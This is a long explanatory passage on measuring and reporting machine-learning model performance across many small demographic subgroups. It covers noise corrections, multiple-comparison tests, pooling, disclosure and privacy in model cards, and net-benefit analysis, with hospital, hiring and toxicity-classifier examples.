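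The gap between the best and worst groups is more alarming. With 140 equal groups, the normal approximation puts the highest and lowest results about 5.25 standard errors apart on average. Each standard error is 4.2 points, so the expected gap is about 22 points. The table might show one group at 96% and another at 74% even though the model treats everyone alike, and a journalist could write a damning story about the difference.

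Measured sensitivity would vary even more by chance. If every group had seven positive cases and a true sensitivity of 80%, about 29 groups would score 100%, and four or five would score 43% or less.

Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, showed that this problem affects the usual ways of summarising differences between groups, including the best result minus the worst, the best divided by the worst, and the average distance from the mean. They divided 5,000 simulated people into between 5 and 150 equal groups whose true performance they knew. Every measure exaggerated the differences on average, and the exaggeration grew with the number of groups. A developer who compares 15 age bands with 40 languages could therefore conclude that a model's performance varies more by language than by age when the true variation is the same.

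Their correction uses the variance, which is roughly the average squared distance of the groups from their mean. Chance inflates the variance by a known amount, the average of the groups' squared standard errors, which the correction subtracts. Suppose the accuracies of the 140 groups have a standard deviation of 6 points, or a variance of 36. The average squared standard error is about 18, and subtracting it leaves about 18. The true standard deviation is therefore just over 4 points, and about half the variance in the table was noise.

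A common way to put an interval around the corrected figure is the bootstrap, in which a computer draws many new samples from the test data and measures how much the result changes. Each new draw adds a second round of chance variation, so Lum and colleagues subtract a larger amount to remove both. In simulations where the groups were truly equal, the 95% intervals never contained the true value with the simple correction, but did more than 99% of the time with the larger one. On a well-known set of American census records, the uncorrected intervals indicated clear differences in true positive rate by race and by age, while the corrected ones were consistent with no difference.

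The correction shows how much groups differ overall but not which group the model performs badly for. A single group 20 points below the other 139 would add only about 3 to the variance, an increase that could easily occur by chance. The correction is still worth making before anyone tries to fix a model. *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) warns of "fairness overfitting", in which training a model to remove chance gaps makes it less useful without making it fairer.

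### Collecting more data for chosen groups

Of the possible remedies, collecting more data requires the fewest assumptions. But estimating an accuracy of 85% with a margin of error of 5 percentage points takes about 196 people per group, or more than 27,000 for all 140 combinations, so most developers will have to choose a few combinations to measure.

Evaluators can save effort by selecting positive cases instead of testing people at random. Sutariya and Petersen (2025), in *meval*, built a test set of chest X-rays by drawing 35 positive cases of each of 11 labels from each of five racial groups, or fewer where 35 weren't available. Because one X-ray can have several labels, they needed only 1,757 images. With 35 cases and a sensitivity of 80%, the margin of error is about 13 percentage points. If 10% of people have a condition, finding 35 cases through random testing would take about 350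 people per group.

A test set built this way no longer resembles the population. The sensitivity for each group is still valid, but accuracy and the false discovery rate depend on how common the condition is, so the developer has to reweight them. The method also assumes that the extra people resemble the rest of their group, which may not be true of volunteers a charity recruited in one city.

Developers may also have a reason not to collect more data on small groups. Himmelreich and colleagues point out that if a model counts as fair until someone proves otherwise, more data can only turn an inconclusive gap into a proven one.

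### Allowing for many comparisons

A developer can also make the test stricter. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% level by the number of tests, so the developer tests each of the 140 groups at the 0.036% level. This keeps the chance of any false alarm to at most 5%. In the example, a group now has to score about 15 points below the rest to count as different, instead of 8. If the model's true accuracy for one group is 75%, the chance of detecting the problem falls from about 63% to 16%.

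Sutariya and Petersen's software uses the Holm–Bonferroni method, a refinement of the Bonferroni correction. It ranks the groups by how surprising their results would be if there were no real gap, starting with the most surprising, and relaxes the threshold slightly after each group that passes. This protects against false alarms as well as the Bonferroni correction does and misses slightly fewer real gaps.

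Any such correction works only if the developer counts every comparison. If a developer looks at 431 groups and picks the 20 most striking, correcting for only 20 tests is far too lenient.

Cherian and Candès (2023), in *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing*, distinguish between flagging groups that may have a problem and certifying that groups are well served. A false flag leads to some extra investigation, while a false certificate can leave people with a faulty model. For flagging, they therefore accept some false alarms but limit the expected share of flagged groups that are false alarms. This expected share is also a false discovery rate, but for groups instead of people.

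They applied the method to COMPAS, a program that predicts whether defendants will reoffend, using records of 6,781 people. They set it to flag combinations of race, sex and age with a false positive rate at least 5 percentage points above average, and allowed 10% of the flags to be wrong. It flagged nearly every group under 25. Earlier work had found a high false positive rate for Black defendants, and this analysis found the problem mainly among younger Black defendants.

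For certification, Cherian and Candès calculate bounds that hold for all groups at once. They resample the test data many times and record the largest error in any group's result each time, after scaling the errors so that the smallest groups do not dominate. The 95th percentile of these recorded errors sets the margins for the whole table. In large samples, there is a 95% chance that every bound is correct, so a reader can choose any row after seeing the results and still rely on it. The method also accounts for overlap between groups, such as women and women over 60. The Bonferroni correction does not, which makes it stricter than necessary.

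Small groups still get wide bounds, and the guarantee weakens when the whole test set is small. In simulations, bounds meant to hold 90% of the time held 81% to 87% of the time with 100 to 400 examples, and 88% to 91% with 1,600.

Whichever of these methods is used, failing to detect a difference between groups does not show that the model performs equally well for them. Herlihy and colleagues detected no differences in false negative rates between their groups of patients, and concluded that the samples were too small to tell whether the rates differed.

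### Borrowing strength from other groups

Results for other groups can improve the estimate for a small one. The simplest method takes a weighted average of the group's own result and the overall result, giving the group's own result a weight of n/(n + λ), where n is the group's size. *MESD* (Popoola and Sheppard, 2026) uses this formula to compare how stable a model's explanations are across groups. A larger λ moves small groups' estimates closer to the overall result. Empirical Bayes sets the size of this shift by comparing the noise in the results with the real differences between groups.

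In the 140-group example, where half the variance was noise, λ is about 70. If a group's measured accuracy is 70% and overall accuracy is 85%, the group's adjusted accuracy is 71% if it has 700 people, 77% if it has 71, and 83% if it has 10.

These adjusted figures are closer to the truth on average, because an extreme result in a small group is usually partly luck. But the method assumes that the group is probably much like the others. If the model really fails on the group of 10, readers won't see that from the figure of 83%.

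Regression can estimate a small group's result using data from similar groups instead of from everyone. For example, it can estimate a result for older Black women from the results for older people, Black people and women. The estimate can be badly wrong when attributes interact, as skin type and gender did in Gender Shades.

Herlihy and colleagues guard against this by giving their regression a term for every full combination, as well as terms for single attributes and for facts such as earlier hospital visits. A penalty keeps each term at or near zero unless the data support it. With no penalty, the method returns each group's raw result, and with a very heavy one it gives every group the same figure. The researchers choose the penalty that best predicts held-back data.

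On the hospital records, this method and two older ones that pull results towards the average were much more accurate than the raw results, especially for groups of 25 or fewer. Certainty improved less. The regression's confidence intervals were at most about 20% narrower than the usual ones, which would reduce a margin of error of 30 points to 24. A competing Bayesian method gave narrower intervals, but they missed the true value too often. Pooling therefore gives a better estimate for a small group, but cannot replace data about it.

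*Can You Rely on Your Model Evaluation?* (2023) proposes generating artificial test data. On census records, this gave more accurate results for combined groups than the real test data alone. The real data also left many gaps in the table because the researchers required at least 100 people per group. (That minimum would leave the 140-group table empty if its groups were equal in size.) But a program that generates artificial members of a rare group has few real members to learn from, so its results are better used to decide where to collect data than to fill in a model card.

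### When to print, pool or withhold a figure

Many developers set a minimum group size, but no single number suits every measure. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues, 2025) calculates the smallest group for which a result could show that a model disadvantages it. If a model refuses 30% of applicants overall, six refusals in a group of ten are enough evidence at the 5% level. If it refuses 90%, even 34 refusals out of 34 are not enough. The paper uses a Bayesian method when there are fewer than 30 acceptances or refusals, either inside or outside the group. This threshold is for choosing a method and doesn't justify hiding the result.

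A model card should report a noisy figure with its counts and interval, for instance "6 of 7 cases caught (95% interval: 49% to 97%)", so that readers can see how uncertain it is. New York City's rules on hiring software let auditors leave out very small categories, but Lum and colleagues warn that dropping small groups can marginalise them further. If hundreds of groups have noisy figures, the developer can limit the main table to groups with a margin of error of 10 percentage points or less and put the rest in a separate file.

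Developers should pool groups that are likely to be alike for the task, and decide which ones before seeing the results. Joining neighbouring age bands or dropping one attribute is usually better than putting unrelated minorities into "other", which Herlihy and colleagues criticise. Dropping disability from the example doubles the average group to 143 people and cuts the margin of error from 8.3 points to 5.9. The card should still have a row for disabled people as a whole. If a figure comes from a regression or a weighted average, the card should say so and give the raw counts beside it.

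A developer should withhold a figure if it could reveal something about an identifiable person. Suppose the card for the German warehouse-hiring model reports that three women over 60 with a first language other than German applied and that the model rejected all three. Anyone who knows that one of these women applied can tell that she was rejected. A rate of 0% or 100% reveals the result for everyone in a group, however large the group is. Statistical offices often hide counts below a minimum such as 5 or 10, and a developer can do the same, with a higher minimum for dangerous information such as a person's legal status. The developer can still name the group in the card and give the reason for withholding the figure, for example "fewer than 10 applicants".

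Hiding one row may not be enough, because readers can subtract the other rows from the total. If the card reports that the model rejected 20 of 40 women and gives results for 37 of them by age and language, readers can work out how many of the other three were rejected. The developer then has to hide a second row or round the totals. The developer should also compare each updated card with the previous version, because a row that grows from 50 people to 51 can reveal the result for the person who was added.

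## Summarising results for many groups, with a hospital model as the example

A results table with 30 rows is hard to act on. A hospital comparing two models, or a developer comparing several hundred versions of one model, usually wants a single figure for how unequally each performs across groups. Different ways of calculating that figure can lead to opposite conclusions.

### One model, 30 groups

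In *Beyond Demographic Balance*, Al Noman, Hashem and colleagues (2026) studied a model that predicts which intensive-care patients will die. Their data came from MIMIC-IV, a public collection of anonymised records from a Boston hospital. They tested the model on 4,400 stays, 494 of which ended in death, and grouped the patients by ethnicity (five categories), gender (two) and insurance (three). The insurance categories were Medicare, which mainly covers Americans over 65, Medicaid, which covers people on low incomes, and "Other" for everything else. The 30 combinations ranged from 9 to 817 patients, and half of them had five deaths or fewer.

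The researchers compared five versions of the model. They left the first unchanged, removed the sensitive attributes from the second, reweighted the training examples for the third, and rescaled the risk scores in the fourth. For the fifth, they drew the same number of patients from each of the 30 groups and retrained only the model's last layers on them. The results by combined group come from this fifth version.

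The model predicted 33 of 41 deaths among Black patients, a sensitivity of 0.805. Its sensitivity was 0.944 (17 of 18 deaths) for Black women on Medicare and 0.400 (2 of 5) for Black women with "Other" insurance. Reporting by race alone would hide this apparent gap, but the 95% Wilson intervals, 74% to 99% for the Medicare group and 12% to 77% for the "Other" group, just overlap.

Overlapping intervals don't prove that two groups are alike. If this pair were the only one tested, the difference would be statistically significant, since chance would produce a gap this large about 2% of the time. But the study focuses on ten larger groups, each with at least 100 patients and five deaths, which form 45 pairs. Even if the model worked equally well for all ten groups, we could expect up to about one pair to differ this much. Al Noman and colleagues describe the 0.400 as imprecise.

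| Group | Patients | Deaths | Sensitivity (95% interval) | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black women, Medicare | 113 | 18 | 94% (74–99) | 12% |
| Black women, Other insurance | 106 | 5 | 40% (12–77) | 19% |
| "Other" ethnicity, women, Medicare | 129 | 24 | 92% (74–98) | 37% |
| "Other" ethnicity, women, Other insurance | 117 | 27 | 96% (82–99) | 21% |
| "Other" ethnicity, men, Medicare | 153 | 26 | 100% (87–100) | 34% |
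| "Other" ethnicity, men, Other insurance | 207 | 27 | 100% (88–100) | 23% |
| White women, Medicare | 680 | 86 | 71% (61–79) | 22% |
| White women, Other insurance | 543 | 41 | 68% (53–80) | 15% |
| White men, Medicare | 797 | 101 | 78% (69–85) | 23% |
| White men, Other insurance | 817 | 64 | 73% (62–83) | 19% |

Some smaller differences in the table have much better support. Among the four groups of White patients, the false positive rate ranges from 15% for women with Other insurance to 23% for men on Medicare. Each group had more than 500 survivors, and the gap is too large to attribute to chance, even after correcting for all 45 pairs of groups. The differences in sensitivity among these four groups could easily be due to chance, because sensitivity is calculated only from the patients who died, and each group had between 41 and 101 deaths.

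For patients whose ethnicity is recorded as "Other", the false positive rate is 28% overall and between 21% and 37% in the four combined groups. The highest and lowest of these would not pass a corrected test. But if we put men and women together, the model wrongly flagged 35% of surviving Medicare patients and 23% of those with Other insurance. White patients show the same pattern, at 23% and 18%. Age is a likely reason, since most Medicare patients are old. (Black women went the other way, though with only about 100 survivors in each group.)

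Sensitivity differs most clearly between ethnicities. In the table, the model predicted 101 of 104 deaths among patients of "Other" ethnicity but only 215 of 292 among White patients. A reader who looked only at the most striking pair of rows would have missed this difference.

### A model that looks good on one measure

The version trained on reweighted examples had a false positive rate close to zero for every ethnicity, gender and type of insurance. Because these rates were nearly equal, a card that reported only them would have made this version look like the fairest of the five. But its median sensitivity was only about 15% to 45% across the ethnic groups, compared with roughly 70% to 96% for the other versions. A model with 30% sensitivity would miss about 346 of the 494 deaths, while one with 80% sensitivity would miss about 99.

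Accuracy would not have revealed this, because a program that predicted survival for everyone would be right for 89% of these patients. The reweighted model also did well on AUROC, a common measure of how well a model ranks people by risk. It is the probability that a randomly chosen patient who died had a higher score than a randomly chosen patient who survived.

*Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) shows how a model can rank patients well and still be useless. Its example is ADNEX, which estimates the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant. Dividing all of ADNEX's estimates by 100 would not change the AUROC, because the patients would stay in the same order. But even a woman who almost certainly had cancer would get an estimate below 1%, and her doctors would advise against the more extensive operation.

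Something similar may have happened to the reweighted model. Al Noman and colleagues counted a score above 0.5 as a prediction of death for every version. If reweighting lowered all the scores without changing their order much, a lower cut-off would recover many of the missed deaths. The retrained version's scores, by contrast, seem too high. Of the 782 White patients it flagged, 227 (29%) died. If its scores were accurate probabilities, more than half of the patients above 0.5 would have died.

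The retrained version cut false alarms without losing much sensitivity. For Medicare patients, the median false positive rate fell from about 31% with the original model to 23%. For patients with each of the other two types of insurance, it fell from 23% to 18%. Sensitivity stayed around 80% or higher. Whether the retrained version is the best one depends on how serious a false alarm is for the hospital.

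### Five ways to get one figure

Let r_g be the result for group g, such as sensitivity, r the result for everyone, and w_g the group's share of the population. The last two columns show each summary for an example from Wang and colleagues, in which two models have different true positive rates for three groups. We assume here that the groups are equal in size.

| Summary | Formula | Rates 0.1, 0.2, 0.8 | Rates 0.1, 0.6, 0.8 |
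|---|---|---|---|
| Largest pairwise gap | max r_g − min r_g | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Largest gap from the average | max \|r_g − r\| | 0.43 | 0.40 |
| Ratio of worst to best | min r_g / max r_g | 0.125 | 0.125 |
| Largest size-weighted gap | max w_g × \|r_g − r\| | 0.14 | 0.13 |
| Minimum standard | r_g ≥ s for every g | lowest is 0.10 | lowest is 0.10 |

The first model fails two of the three groups and the second fails one, but no row of the table shows a clear difference between them. Wang and colleagues use this example to criticise the largest pairwise gap as a measure. It uses only the results for the best and worst groups, so it leaves out more results as a developer adds groups.

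With small groups, the largest gap also depends heavily on which groups the developer leaves out. Across all 30 groups in the hospital study, sensitivity ranged from 33% to 100%, a gap of 67 points. The 33% comes from a group with three deaths, of which the model predicted one. If we include only groups with at least five deaths, the gap is 60 points, and with at least ten, it is 32. A developer could therefore report a smaller gap by raising the minimum number of deaths.

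The gap from the average uses a steadier point of comparison, but the largest group influences that average most. White patients account for 304 of the 494 deaths, so their results largely determine the overall sensitivity. Wang and colleagues warn that smaller groups will therefore show the largest deviations far more often. A reader of such a table may treat the majority's result as the norm from which other groups depart.

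Ghosh and colleagues prefer the ratio of the lowest result to the highest, where 1 means that all groups fare alike. A ratio can suit rare errors, for which a gap in percentage points looks tiny. But the ratio depends on whether the card reports successes or errors. If a model predicts 98% of deaths in one group and 96% in another, the ratio is about 0.98, but the ratio for missed deaths, 2% and 4%, is 0.5.

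Some ratio measures deal with small groups by adding a few imaginary cases to each one before calculating its rate, which pulls extreme rates towards the middle. Němeček and colleagues point out that this fails when there are many protected attributes, because the groups become so small that the rate depends largely on the number of imaginary cases added.

Another weakness of gaps and ratios is that a developer can improve them by making the model worse for the group it serves best. In *Understanding algorithmic fairness for clinical prediction in terms of subgroup net benefit*, Benitez-Aurioles, Joules and colleagues (2024) object to this "levelling down" in medicine, where it harms some patients without helping any others. If the hospital's model began to miss a quarter of the deaths among patients of "Other" ethnicity, the gap between them and White patients would almost disappear.

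A minimum standard avoids this. The hospital might require a sensitivity of at least 70% in every group, which it can meet only by improving results for groups below that level. But someone has to choose the threshold, and groups at 71% and 99% both pass. A card could reasonably report both the lowest result and the largest gap.

Popular software tools come with this choice already made. When Lum and colleagues surveyed them in 2022, Microsoft's Fairlearn calculated its summary from the best and worst group results, while tools from IBM and LinkedIn used an index that economists developed to measure inequality. Google's tool showed a chart and left users to compare the bars. Neither Fairlearn nor LinkedIn's tool gave a margin of error for its summary. A card that reports a "disparity score" should therefore give the formula as well as the name of the software.

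### Rankings that outlast the gap

The same group can also come last every time even when a model's gap is small. Wang and colleagues tested this on their census data with a model that predicts whether someone has a high income. They compared Black women, Black men, white women and white men, focusing on the group in which high incomes were rarest (A) and the group in which they were most common (B). They ranked the four groups by true positive rate, from 1 (highest) to 4 (lowest), and averaged the ranks over five runs.

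| Training method | Largest gap (points) | Average rank of A | Average rank of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 13.9 | 4.0 | 1.0 |
| Reweighting | 2.8 | 3.0 | 1.6 |
| Method of Kearns and colleagues | 6.7 | 4.0 | 1.0 |

Kearns and colleagues' auditor-and-learner method, developed to counter fairness gerrymandering, halved the gap, but group A still came last and group B first in every run. Reweighting shrank the gap to under 3 points and made the order somewhat less consistent, though B stayed ahead of A on average. The same was true of the other three methods that Wang and colleagues tried.

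They care about such a small gap because many models affect the same person. If a bank, a landlord and an employer all use models that do slightly worse for group A, the disadvantages add up, even though each model would pass a check on the size of its largest gap.

For larger numbers of groups, Wang and colleagues propose using Kendall's tau, a rank correlation. One ranking orders the groups by how common the good outcome is in the data, and the other orders them by the model's true positive rate. Tau is the share of pairs of groups that both rankings put in the same order, minus the share they put in opposite orders. A value of 1 means the model reproduces the existing order exactly, and 0 means the two rankings are unrelated. In one comparison of six methods, five had a significant correlation. Which method looked fairest depended on the measure, since the method of Kearns and colleagues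 had the smallest gap but reweighting had the lowest correlation.

This measure needs care outside the setting it was made for. In the hospital table, 37 of the 45 pairs of groups are in the same order by death rate as by sensitivity. The model gives higher scores to groups with higher death rates, so a larger share of their deaths falls above the cut-off. But the groups at the bottom of this ranking are mostly White, and few people would say the model entrenches a social hierarchy. Ranks also don't show how far apart the groups are. When the true rates are nearly equal, the order depends on chance, so a ranking from one test set is weak evidence.

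### Should a gap count for less in a small group?

The size-weighted gap comes from Kearns and colleagues, who needed a definition that would work for an enormous number of groups. A model meets it if, for every group g,

α(g) × β(g) ≤ γ

where β(g) is the difference between the group's rate and the overall rate, and γ is the most unfairness that the developer will tolerate. For acceptance rates, α(g) is the group's share of the population. For false positive rates, it is the share of the population that belongs to the group and does not have the condition. For sensitivity, it is the share that belongs to the group and does have it.

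Suppose γ is 0.01 and the measure is the acceptance rate. A group that makes up half the population may then differ from the average by up to 2 percentage points, while a group that makes up 2% may differ by up to 50. Himmelreich and colleagues object that weighting by size allows larger disparities for small groups, the ones intersectional evaluation was supposed to protect. (Their printed example gives 0.7 × 0.2 as 0.014 instead of 0.14, but the objection follows from the formula, so the error doesn't affect it.) Wang and colleagues object similarly to training methods that use such weights.

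In the hospital example, the model predicted 81% of deaths across the 17 groups with at least five deaths each. The share was 41 points lower for Black women with Other insurance and 7 points lower for White men with Other insurance. After weighting, the gap for the White men is more than twice the gap for the Black women.

Defenders of weighting have two replies. The first is that weighting accounts for how many people are affected. If the model had caught 81% of deaths in both groups, it would have caught about two more among the Black women and four to five more among the White men. A hospital that can fix only one problem might sensibly choose the one that would save more lives.

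The other reply, from Kearns and colleagues, is that nobody can estimate the unweighted gap for a very small group. They prove that with a large enough sample, the weighted gap is close to its true value for every group at once, however many groups the permitted rules describe. If a group makes up a share α of a sample of n people, the standard error of its rate p is √(p(1 − p)/(αn)), which grows without limit as the group shrinks. Weighting the gap multiplies this error by α, giving √(α × p(1 − p)/n), which shrinks along with the group.

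This second reply is correct, but it justifies only part of the reduction for small groups. Noise in a group's rate is proportional to one over the square root of the group's size, so multiplying each gap by √α would be enough to equalise the noise across groups. For a group that makes up 1% of patients, that means dividing the gap by 10, whereas Kearns and colleagues divide it by 100. The extra factor of 10 has to rest on the argument about numbers of people. Many would reject that moral argument, because a Black woman with Other insurance runs the same risk of a missed warning whether there are a hundred patients like her or a hundred thousand.

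### Fair until proven unfair, or the reverse

Himmelreich and colleagues think one should decide what a solution must achieve before choosing a formula. Their objections to weighting and the usual tests can be reduced to three requirements. A verdict on a small group should allow for chance. Small groups should be held to the same standard as large ones. A developer should not get a better verdict by knowing less about a group.

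Ordinary hypothesis tests, which Himmelreich and colleagues use for their own proposal, meet the first two requirements fairly well. The third is harder to meet, because a test has to start from a presumption. Until the data show otherwise, an "optimist" presumes that the model is fair to a group, and a "pessimist" presumes that it is unfair.

Suppose the hospital requires a sensitivity of at least 70% in every group and checks this with 95% Wilson intervals. The optimist objects only when a group's whole interval is below 70%, which happens in none of the 30 groups. The pessimist approves only when the whole interval is above 70%, which happens in five groups: Black women on Medicare and the four "Other" ethnicity groups in the table.

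The optimist's approach favours the model when a group has little data. Predicting only two of five deaths is a poor result, but the group still passes because the upper end of its interval is 77%.

The pessimist rewards data collection but requires more data than most hospitals have. Even if the model predicts every death in a group, the whole interval is above 70% only when there are at least nine deaths. Twenty of the 30 groups had fewer, so no model could have passed for them. If the true sensitivity for Black women with Other insurance were 80%, the hospital would need about 80 deaths to show that it exceeds 70%. At this group's death rate, it would need about 1,700 patients instead of 106. A hospital that required approval for every group would never use any model, even one that would have helped patients in those groups.

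*Overcoming the Resolution Limit* defines a newer measure that turns the optimist's test into a score. Each group's "significant excess" is the distance from zero to the nearer end of the confidence interval for its gap, or zero if the interval includes zero. The measure is the average of these values over all groups. By one standard method, the 41-point shortfall for Black women with Other insurance has an interval that stops about 4 points short of zero, so its significant excess is about 4 points. Correcting for 30 comparisons would reduce it to zero.

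Unlike a plain pass or fail, significant excess separates slight problems from severe ones, and developers who use it won't chase gaps that are only noise. It works well for ranking models, one of its intended uses, as long as the developer tests them all on the same people. Its weakness on a model card is that the score can only fall as the intervals widen, so testing half as many patients would tend to make a model look fairer.

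For a model card, the simplest solution is to run both tests and use three verdicts for each group: the model meets the standard, it falls short, or there is too little data to decide. The hospital's model would meet the standard for 5 groups and fall short for none, with 25 undecided. This is uncomfortable to publish, but it shows which groups need more data, which would be hidden if the report relied on either presumption alone.

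### Which summary would change the hospital's decision

A hospital cannot tell from any of these summaries whether to use the model. Van Calster and colleagues argue that measures such as sensitivity and AUROC are not enough to decide this, because they leave out how much worse one kind of error is than the other. Al Noman and colleagues agree, and decline to name a best version without a clinically meaningful cut-off or a statement of how harmful each kind of error is.

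The cost of errors can come from asking doctors how many needless interventions they would accept for one useful one. For ADNEX, a common answer is nine unnecessary major operations for each cancer properly treated, which corresponds to operating when the probability of cancer is at least 10%. Clinicians in different countries gave cut-offs from 5% to 40%. With a cut-off of t, the net benefit of a model for N patients is

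TP/N − (t/(1 − t)) × FP/N

where TP is the number of true positives and FP the number of false positives. At a cut-off of 10%, t/(1 − t) is 1/9, so nine false alarms cancel out one correct warning.

Suppose a flag from the mortality model brings a senior doctor to the bedside. Among the 2,997 White patients, the retrained version flagged 227 who died and 555 who survived. Suppose also that the reweighted version would have flagged 30% of the 304 patients who died and none who survived. The table gives the number of correct flags minus a penalty for false alarms.

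| Policy | 9 needless visits accepted per useful one | 3 accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Retrained version | 165 | 42 |
| Reweighted version | 91 | 91 |
| Visit everyone | 5 | −594 |
| Visit nobody | 0 | 0 |

A hospital with plenty of senior doctors should choose the retrained version, and one that can barely staff its wards should choose the reweighted one. The two versions are about equally good for a hospital that accepts four needless visits for each useful one. No measure of the gap between groups would have shown which version suits which hospital.

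Net benefit also helps the hospital judge whether patients in each group are better off with the model than without it. At nine visits to one, the retrained version is worth 14 correct warnings per 100 Black women on Medicare and nearly 4 per 100 White women with Other insurance. For Black women with Other insurance, the net benefit is roughly zero, because 19 false alarms offset two correct warnings. Correctly predicting one more death would have made it positive, so the hospital should look at another year's records before relying on the model for this group. A net benefit near zero is also easier to explain to a ward manager than a gap of 41 points.

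Benitez-Aurioles and colleagues adjust net benefit so that it can be compared between groups. The usual formula gives doing nothing a net benefit of zero for every group, although doing nothing does the most harm where the disease is common. Their version starts with the share of each group that stays healthy without treatment and adds the net benefit multiplied by how well the treatment works. They tested it on a model that refers people to a diabetes prevention programme, using records of 477,558 people in Britain. Without the programme, the score was 9,801 per 10,000 for white people and 9,380 for Asian people. With a model that took ethnicity into account, the scores rose to 9,808 and 9,435, narrowing the gap by 48. Sending a random 5% of people to the programme narrowed the gap by 25 but left both groups worse off than doing nothing.

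When places are limited, helping one group more can mean helping another less, and the same scores can measure this trade-off. In a second example, Benitez-Aurioles and colleagues supposed that a lung cancer programme could scan at most 3% of people, and compared the best ways of setting different cut-offs for richer and poorer areas. The choice among them changed the overall benefit by at most 0.8 per 10,000 people, but changed the benefit for the most deprived fifth of the population by 4.2.

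## Writing up the evaluation so that a reader can check it

Al Noman and colleagues published the number of patients, deaths and errors for each of their 30 groups, so readers can calculate their own intervals, merge groups or apply a stricter standard. If the paper had given only percentages, readers could not have seen that the 40% sensitivity for one group came from just five deaths.

### What to disclose, and the mistake each item prevents

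| Item | What a reader may wrongly conclude without it |
|---|---|
| Exact model version | Results for an older model describe the one on offer |
| Test data, and why the developer chose it | A model tested on celebrity portraits works as well on family snapshots |
| Preprocessing | The model copes with inputs that the testers had removed |
| Measure | An "error rate" is a share of healthy people, when it is a share of people flagged |
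| Decision threshold | The error rates will stay the same if the buyer moves the cut-off |
| Uncertainty | A gap that arose by chance is real |
| Group definitions and source of labels | "Asian" or "older" means what the reader assumes |
| Group sizes, including positive cases | Seven cases caught out of seven is as good as 700 out of 700 |
| Groups not tested | The model has no problem with groups that the card leaves out |
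| Who ran the test | An outsider confirmed the developer's figures |
| Results withheld | The table shows everything the developer found |

Preprocessing can remove the cases on which a model fails. Mitchell and colleagues give dropping images without faces as one example of preprocessing. If a face-detection program selects the images to drop and misses darker faces more often, it will remove some of the worst failures from the test before anyone counts them. A card should therefore state how many examples the testers removed, from which groups, and what the product does with such inputs in ordinary use.

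The format of a test also affects the result. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) give an example in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* OpenAI's report on its o3 model included a test of troubleshooting in virology laboratories. Both o3 and its predecessor o1 scored 59% when they had to pick one correct answer from a list. SecureBio, which developed the test, later tested both models with a harder format, in which they had to identify every correct answer. o3 then scored 44% and o1 scored 35%, a difference that the easier format had not shown.

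Many buyers set their own decision threshold, so results at a single threshold are often not enough. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that a digital card include a slider that shows the error rates at each threshold. A printed card can give results at two or three thresholds.

Besides the tester's name, readers also need to know who paid the tester and whether the tester could publish a bad result without the developer's consent. SecureBio, which assesses models for biological risks before release, has published some of its findings independently of the developers.

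### A sample entry

The entry below is for the German warehouse-hiring model. All the figures are invented.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Model version | Screener 3.2, released on 4 May 2026, with default settings. We retrained the model after version 3.1, so earlier results do not apply. |
| Test data | 4,000 applications to eight warehouses in 2025, drawn at random. We chose them because the model is for the same kind of job. We did not train the model on any of them. |
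| Preprocessing | We removed names and photographs, as the product does. The program could not read 63 applications. We counted these as rejections, because the product rejects them too. |
| Measure | The false rejection rate, which is the share of suitable applicants whom the model rejects. Two recruiters who had not seen the scores judged who was suitable, and a third settled disagreements. We chose this measure because recruiters interview everyone the model accepts but never see the people it rejects. |
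| Threshold | 60 out of 100. At 70, the overall rate rises from 12% to 19%. |
| Uncertainty | 95% Wilson intervals. These do not allow for mistakes by the recruiters. |
| Groups | Sex, age and first language, which applicants stated on the form. We fixed the age bands before the test. |
| Group sizes | See the results below. |
| Not tested | Disability, because applicants told us they feared the answer would count against them, and ethnicity, because the form does not ask about it. |
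| Tester | Our own data team. Nobody outside the company has repeated the test. |
| Withheld | Results by first language for women over 50, because fewer than 10 suitable applicants in this group had a first language other than German. |

| Group | Suitable applicants | Wrongly rejected | Rate (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women 18–24 | 210 | 25 | 12% (8–17) |
| Women 25–39 | 340 | 34 | 10% (7–14) |
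| Women 40–50 | 180 | 22 | 12% (8–18) |
| Women over 50 | 96 | 21 | 22% (15–31) |
| Men 18–24 | 420 | 67 | 16% (13–20) |
| Men 25–39 | 610 | 61 | 10% (8–13) |
| Men 40–50 | 290 | 32 | 11% (8–15) |
| Men over 50 | 154 | 20 | 13% (9–19) |
| Everyone | 2,300 | 282 | 12% (11–14) |

Below the table, the developer could add: "We also searched all combinations of sex, age and first language with at least 100 applicants. The highest rate was for men under 25 whose first language is not German, at 26% (31 of 118). In a second sample it was 24% (27 of 112). Before the test, we decided to retrain the model if any group's rate was more than 5 points above the overall rate. Two groups exceed that limit, so we are retraining the model."

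A works council could use this entry to add up the rows for women, ask why the company is still selling version 3.2, or challenge the measure. If the recruiters themselves underrate older women, some suitable women never appear in the second column, and the true rate for women over 50 is worse than 22%. Readers can't tell from the entry whether this happened, but they can raise the question because they know who judged the applicants.

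### The toxicity card

The card for Jigsaw's toxicity classifier in the 2019 paper shows how to report two of these items, the version and the test data. It gives results for versions 1 and 5 side by side. Version 1 did poorly on comments containing words such as "gay". Version 5, which came after Jigsaw had worked to reduce the bias, treated such terms more equally. If the card had named only "the toxicity model", a forum still running version 1 could have cited version 5's results as its own.

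Jigsaw tested the classifier on artificial comments because real ones would have made the comparison between terms unfair. Much of what people write online about frequently attacked groups is abusive, so a sample of real comments containing "gay" would include a larger share of toxic ones than a sample containing "tall". The testers instead inserted each term into the same set of toxic and harmless sentences, so any difference in the scores came from the term itself.

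The card also states that this method is limited because the test covers "only a small set of very specific comments". Version 5 may still have misjudged sarcasm, or a gay writer using an old insult affectionately. Two other items on the checklist would have helped. The card's measure describes how well the scores separate toxic from harmless comments across all thresholds, so a forum that hides every comment scoring above 0.8 can't tell how many harmless ones it will hide. The card also doesn't state who ran the test. Lucy Vasserman, a co-author of the 2019 paper, also co-wrote the research that introduced the artificial comments. Tech Brew's *How Google’s forum moderation tool makes AI chatbots nicer* (2023) describes her as Jigsaw's head of engineering and product.

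Tech Brew reported that Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic later used the classifier, through a service called Perspective API, to evaluate the toxicity of their models' output and to clean training data. *Bye Bye Perspective API* (2026) found 241 research papers involving the service, 61 of which used it to evaluate language models.

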